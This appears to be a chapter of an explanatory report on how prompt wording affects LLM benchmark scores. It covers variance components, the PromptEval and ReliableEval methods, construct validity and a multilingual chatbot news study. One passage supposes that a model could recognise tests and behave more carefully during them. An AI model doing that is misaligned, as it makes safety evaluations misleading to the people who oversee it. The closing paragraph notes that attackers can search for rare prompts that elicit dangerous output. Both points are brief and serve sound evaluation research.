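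A worst-case score falls as the number of wordings grows, so it is hard to compare between problems with different numbers of wordings. Thakur and colleagues tested between 3 and 92 rewordings per problem, and the average gap between the worst and best scores was 74.7 points. Using the same number of rewordings for every problem would make the worst-case score easier to interpret.

The worst prompt may also be one that the scoring program handles badly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models with five prompt variants but excluded one, a change of format, from its measure of spread. On ARC-Challenge, that variant's effect came from how the evaluation software handled it rather than from the models' robustness. Excluding it seems right for a claim about the models, but a company using the same software would still want to know about the problem.

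Best-case scores can overstate what a model knows. Faghih and colleagues describe the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording as latent knowledge, but lucky guesses also raise that share. To test whether models could use this knowledge, they had the models paraphrase each question before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined to answer less often.

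### How questions and prompts contribute to the error

To estimate a mean over many prompts, an evaluator has to divide a budget between questions, prompts and repeated runs. A method from educational testing, generalizability theory, splits the variation in scores into parts, called variance components, and calculates how much each part would contribute under a different design. If a model answers N questions under each of V prompts, R times each, the variance of its mean score is

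σ²_question / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_question×prompt / (N · V) + σ²_repeat / (N · V · R).

This assumes that the evaluator picked the questions and prompts at random from larger sets. A long benchmark isn't enough because adding questions doesn't reduce the second term, whose denominator contains only the number of prompts.

The table gives an invented example for a model that answers about 80% of questions correctly. The variance components are 0.10 for questions, 0.0009 for prompts (a standard deviation of 3 points), and 0.03 each for the interaction and for repeated runs.

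| Design | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one prompt | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, each under ten prompts | 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 questions, 100 under each of ten prompts | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The last design takes no more compute than the first and has half the error, so an evaluator who only wants a mean over prompts doesn't need to run the whole benchmark with each prompt. Repeating every question under one prompt would help even less than adding questions, because it reduces only the last term.

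Comparing two models under the same prompts cancels out any effect the models share, but the model-by-prompt interaction remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that use LLM judges. If a judge favours one system, running more items can't remove that error. The paper also criticises earlier applications of the theory for measuring how reliably evaluators tell *items* apart, when a benchmark is supposed to tell *systems* apart.

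This distinction matters for *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which reports that prompts add little variance compared with other sources. The study treats three prompt styles as a sample of all commonly used strategies, and it is designed to distinguish items and observations, not models. Three prompts are also a small sample. For three values drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the observed standard deviation.

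The estimates also depend on how the evaluator assigns wordings to questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates question difficulty, sensitivity to prompts and run-to-run variation, but each question has its own set of changed versions. This design can't separate the effect of a type of change from its interaction with a particular question, and the paper treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes estimating the components in a pilot study and using them to plan the main study. It warns that the resulting advice depends on which prompts and judges the pilot used.

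### PromptEval

A mean can hide a few very bad prompts, so an evaluator may want the whole distribution of scores. Testing 100 prompts on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method, PromptEval, which works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a pool of prompts, such as 100 layouts of the same instruction.
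2. A program picks one of the prompts it has used least so far, and pairs it with one of the questions it has used least. It continues until the budget runs out.
3. The model answers each pair, and the program marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program fits a formula for the chance of a correct answer, P = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ). Here θᵢ measures how well prompt i works for this model, βⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and σ is the logistic function from item response theory.
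5. For each prompt, the program keeps the marks it has, fills in the missing ones with the predicted chances, and takes the average.
6. The program sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the median or any other percentile.

In more elaborate versions, the program predicts θᵢ from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning. When a prompt has few answers, the program can then also use information from similar prompts. All versions assume that a prompt shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. If a prompt lowers accuracy only on geometry questions, the formula will predict individual answers badly. The average for that prompt may still be about right, because the program tests it on a varied sample of questions.

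Polo and colleagues compared the estimates with complete data from three benchmarks. On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate percentiles over 100 prompts with as many answers as two single-prompt runs, about 2% of the answers a full evaluation requires. For a single task, 200 answers were often enough to estimate the median, but the extremes usually needed more, so estimates for the worst and best prompts are the least precise.

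Polo and colleagues suggest using the median score for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user who doesn't know how to write prompts. What these percentiles represent depends on the prompts in the pool. If the pool contains 100 layouts designed by researchers, the 5th percentile reflects a poor layout, not a prompt from an inexperienced user, who might leave out half the question. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the prompts.

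They also applied the method to LLM judges, using 100 versions of the judge's prompt to compare four models of similar ability. The ranking changed in 36% of the versions, so the choice of a single judge prompt can also determine how similar models rank.

### How many prompts are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed a way to choose how many prompts to test. The evaluator first sets an acceptable error, and they suggest one percentage point with a 90% chance of staying within it. The evaluator then defines a set of allowed changes, such as new instructions or option labels, and runs a cheap reference model on a large sample of the resulting prompts. Repeatedly drawing smaller samples from those results shows how many prompts are enough to stay within that error. Finally, the evaluator tests every model on that many random prompts and reports the spread as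 well as the average.

The number of prompts required depends mainly on how much scores vary between prompts. If their standard deviation is s points, about (1.645 × s)² random prompts are needed for the mean score to lie within one point of the true mean 90% of the time. That gives 3 prompts for a standard deviation of 1 point, 11 for 2 points and 68 for 5. Lior and colleagues found that the number differed between benchmarks and between models, so no single number suits every evaluation. In their tests, a small Llama model needed at least as many prompts as a larger one, which suggests that the number found with a small model is a safe estimate for a larger one.

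The procedure has two limits. Lior and colleagues used a sample of 100 prompts to represent all possible prompts. The average score of a smaller sample drawn from those 100 necessarily gets closer to the average of all 100 as the sample grows, so the procedure may recommend too few prompts when scores vary a lot. The one-point margin covers only error from the choice of prompts. GPQA-Diamond, one of their benchmarks, has only 198 questions, which leaves a standard error of about three points however many prompts the evaluator tries.

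*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, followed the approach of Lior and colleagues and used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions. This took 2,131 prompts per model, nearly ten times as many as asking each question once. Qwen3-14B wrote all but three of the versions and was also one of the two automatic judges. It repeatedly failed to reword two of the questions, so a fixed rule swapped the capitalised words on either side of "and" instead.

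The number of prompts matters more for small parts of a benchmark than for the whole. Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 prompts on MMLU. Overall scores varied relatively little across prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every one. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst prompts averaged around 10 points for most models.

Much of that gap could be luck, because a subject has only about 250 questions. If a fifth of a model's answers depended on the wording, and each of those had an even chance of being right, the best and worst of 100 equally good prompts would differ by about 7 points in one subject and 1 point on the whole benchmark. A single prompt may therefore be enough to rank models on MMLU as a whole, but not to claim that one is better at a particular subject.

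### From a score to a claim about use

Testing many prompts makes an estimate more precise, but doesn't show that the estimate measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a company argues that because a model scored 85% on an arithmetic benchmark, it will solve about 85% of the company's customers' arithmetic problems. This argument needs several premises, and the score alone supports only some of them.

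The company has to assume that the replies were scored correctly. Extraction failures can make this assumption false, but it is the easiest one to check, by reading a sample of replies marked wrong.

It also depends on the assumption that the model would have scored about the same with other questions and wordings of the same kind, which the methods above test. Faghih and colleagues usually found differences of at most 5 points in averages over a whole benchmark, which is fairly reassuring. But they also found that GSM8K scores fell for all 13 models, so the original wording tends to produce slightly inflated scores.

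The next premise is that the score reflects arithmetic ability and not, for example, memorised questions or practice with the format. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) questions whether this holds for tests designed for people. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) interprets lower scores on reworded questions as a sign that models have overfitted to the usual phrasing of benchmarks. Faulty rewordings could also lower scores, so newly written problems would be a better test.

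The company must also assume that its customers' requests resemble the test prompts in every way that affects accuracy. Truong and colleagues argue that the two often differ, because well-known benchmarks read like exams or technical documentation while users write informally and leave out context. They describe this as a threat to external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Their own informal prompts came from language models, so a company would need samples of its own traffic to know how much style matters for its customers.

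Finally, the model has to behave in use as it does in the test. Many benchmark prompts have recognisable features, such as four lettered options and a required last line. A model that can tell a test from a real request could try harder, or behave more carefully, during the test. This might matter little for arithmetic, but it could make a safety score misleading. Varying the wording might not help, because a paraphrased exam question still looks like an exam question. An evaluator could put the same problem in a realistic customer message and in a standard test format, then compare the answers. It would be reassuring to find no difference. If the answers differ, the model may have recognised the test, or the realistic message may have been harder to read.

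### Chatbots and the news in Hindi

Suzgun and colleagues tested complete chatbot systems, including their web search, under conditions closer to actual use. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services and had Gemini 3 Flash write five-option multiple-choice questions about them. Six chatbots answered 2,100 questions, usually within 24 hours of the articles' publication.

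Average accuracy was 88.1%, with each language weighted equally. It was between 88.9% and 91.3% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services, but only 79.3% for Hindi, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. If half of a product's users asked in Hindi and the rest were spread evenly over the other five languages, the same results would average about 84.6%.

The researchers attribute the Hindi gap mainly to retrieval, the step in which a chatbot searches for sources. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10–12%. The chatbots answered from the English sources. When answering Hindi questions, chatbots also cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

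Across all six languages, the chatbots found nothing sufficiently relevant in 38.8% of errors, and a related source with different details in 32.7%. These combined figures don't by themselves explain why the chatbots were less accurate in Hindi. Related sources with different details accounted for 38.5% of the Hindi errors and 39.5% of the French ones, although French accuracy was much higher.

The questions also differed between languages because each service covered its own stories. BBC Hindi had more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots found harder in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The study therefore shows that the chatbots were less useful to people asking about BBC Hindi's news, but not how much of the difference came from the language of the prompt. Asking the Hindi questions again in English translation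 would help separate the effects of language and story. If accuracy rose, the language of the search would be a likely cause. If it didn't, the stories were probably harder to find.

A benchmark that tests a model without search could miss this problem, even with perfect Hindi prompts. The multiple-choice format also inflates scores. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots answered without seeing the options, although their ranking stayed the same. Users don't supply five options, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

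### One fixed prompt or a sample of real ones

A fixed prompt still has advantages. It costs a fraction as much to run as a multi-prompt test, other laboratories can repeat it exactly, and every model gets the same instructions. It also prevents developers from trying many prompts and reporting only the best score. A fixed prompt often ranks models well, too. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered scores but barely changed rankings, and concluded that benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good they are.

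The case is weaker when models have similar scores. In the tests by Lior and colleagues, the score ranges of leading models often overlapped, so someone could get the ranking they preferred by choosing among acceptable prompts. The same instructions can also suit one model better than another.

A sample of real requests is better in principle for claims about use. The evaluator would keep the users' spelling and language, add no missing context, have experts write the correct answers, and weight each kind of request by how often it occurs. In practice, the evaluator needs permission to read private messages, and many requests have no single correct answer. Anthropic's study of Claude shows that a developer can analyse hundreds of thousands of anonymised conversations, but it measured the values expressed in them rather than accuracy. Requests also change as people learn what a model can do,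 so the sample would need regular updates, which make new scores harder to compare with older ones.

A benchmark could keep a fixed prompt for comparisons over time and also test models on a smaller, regularly updated sample of real requests. If model rankings on the two begin to differ, the fixed prompt no longer represents real use well enough.

Gibberish, Klingon and symbolic shorthand belong in neither part unless people use them. In the example of models A and B, giving the three kinds of prompt equal weight would increase B's lead from 1.1 points to 5.3, because prompts that account for a tenth of use would count for a third of the score. Adding more invented registers would move the average even further from what customers experience.

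Strange prompts are still useful as stress tests. A large drop in score can show that a model relies on a familiar phrase, or that a product will fail when a customer pastes in garbled text. *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends including unfamiliar variants and reporting the relative drop for each model. Evaluators should also report the original scores, since a fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 20% to 18% are both relative drops of 10%.

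Rare prompts deserve more attention in security tests because an attacker can choose the wording. If one strange prompt in a thousand makes a model give out dangerous instructions, that failure will barely change an average weighted by ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time.
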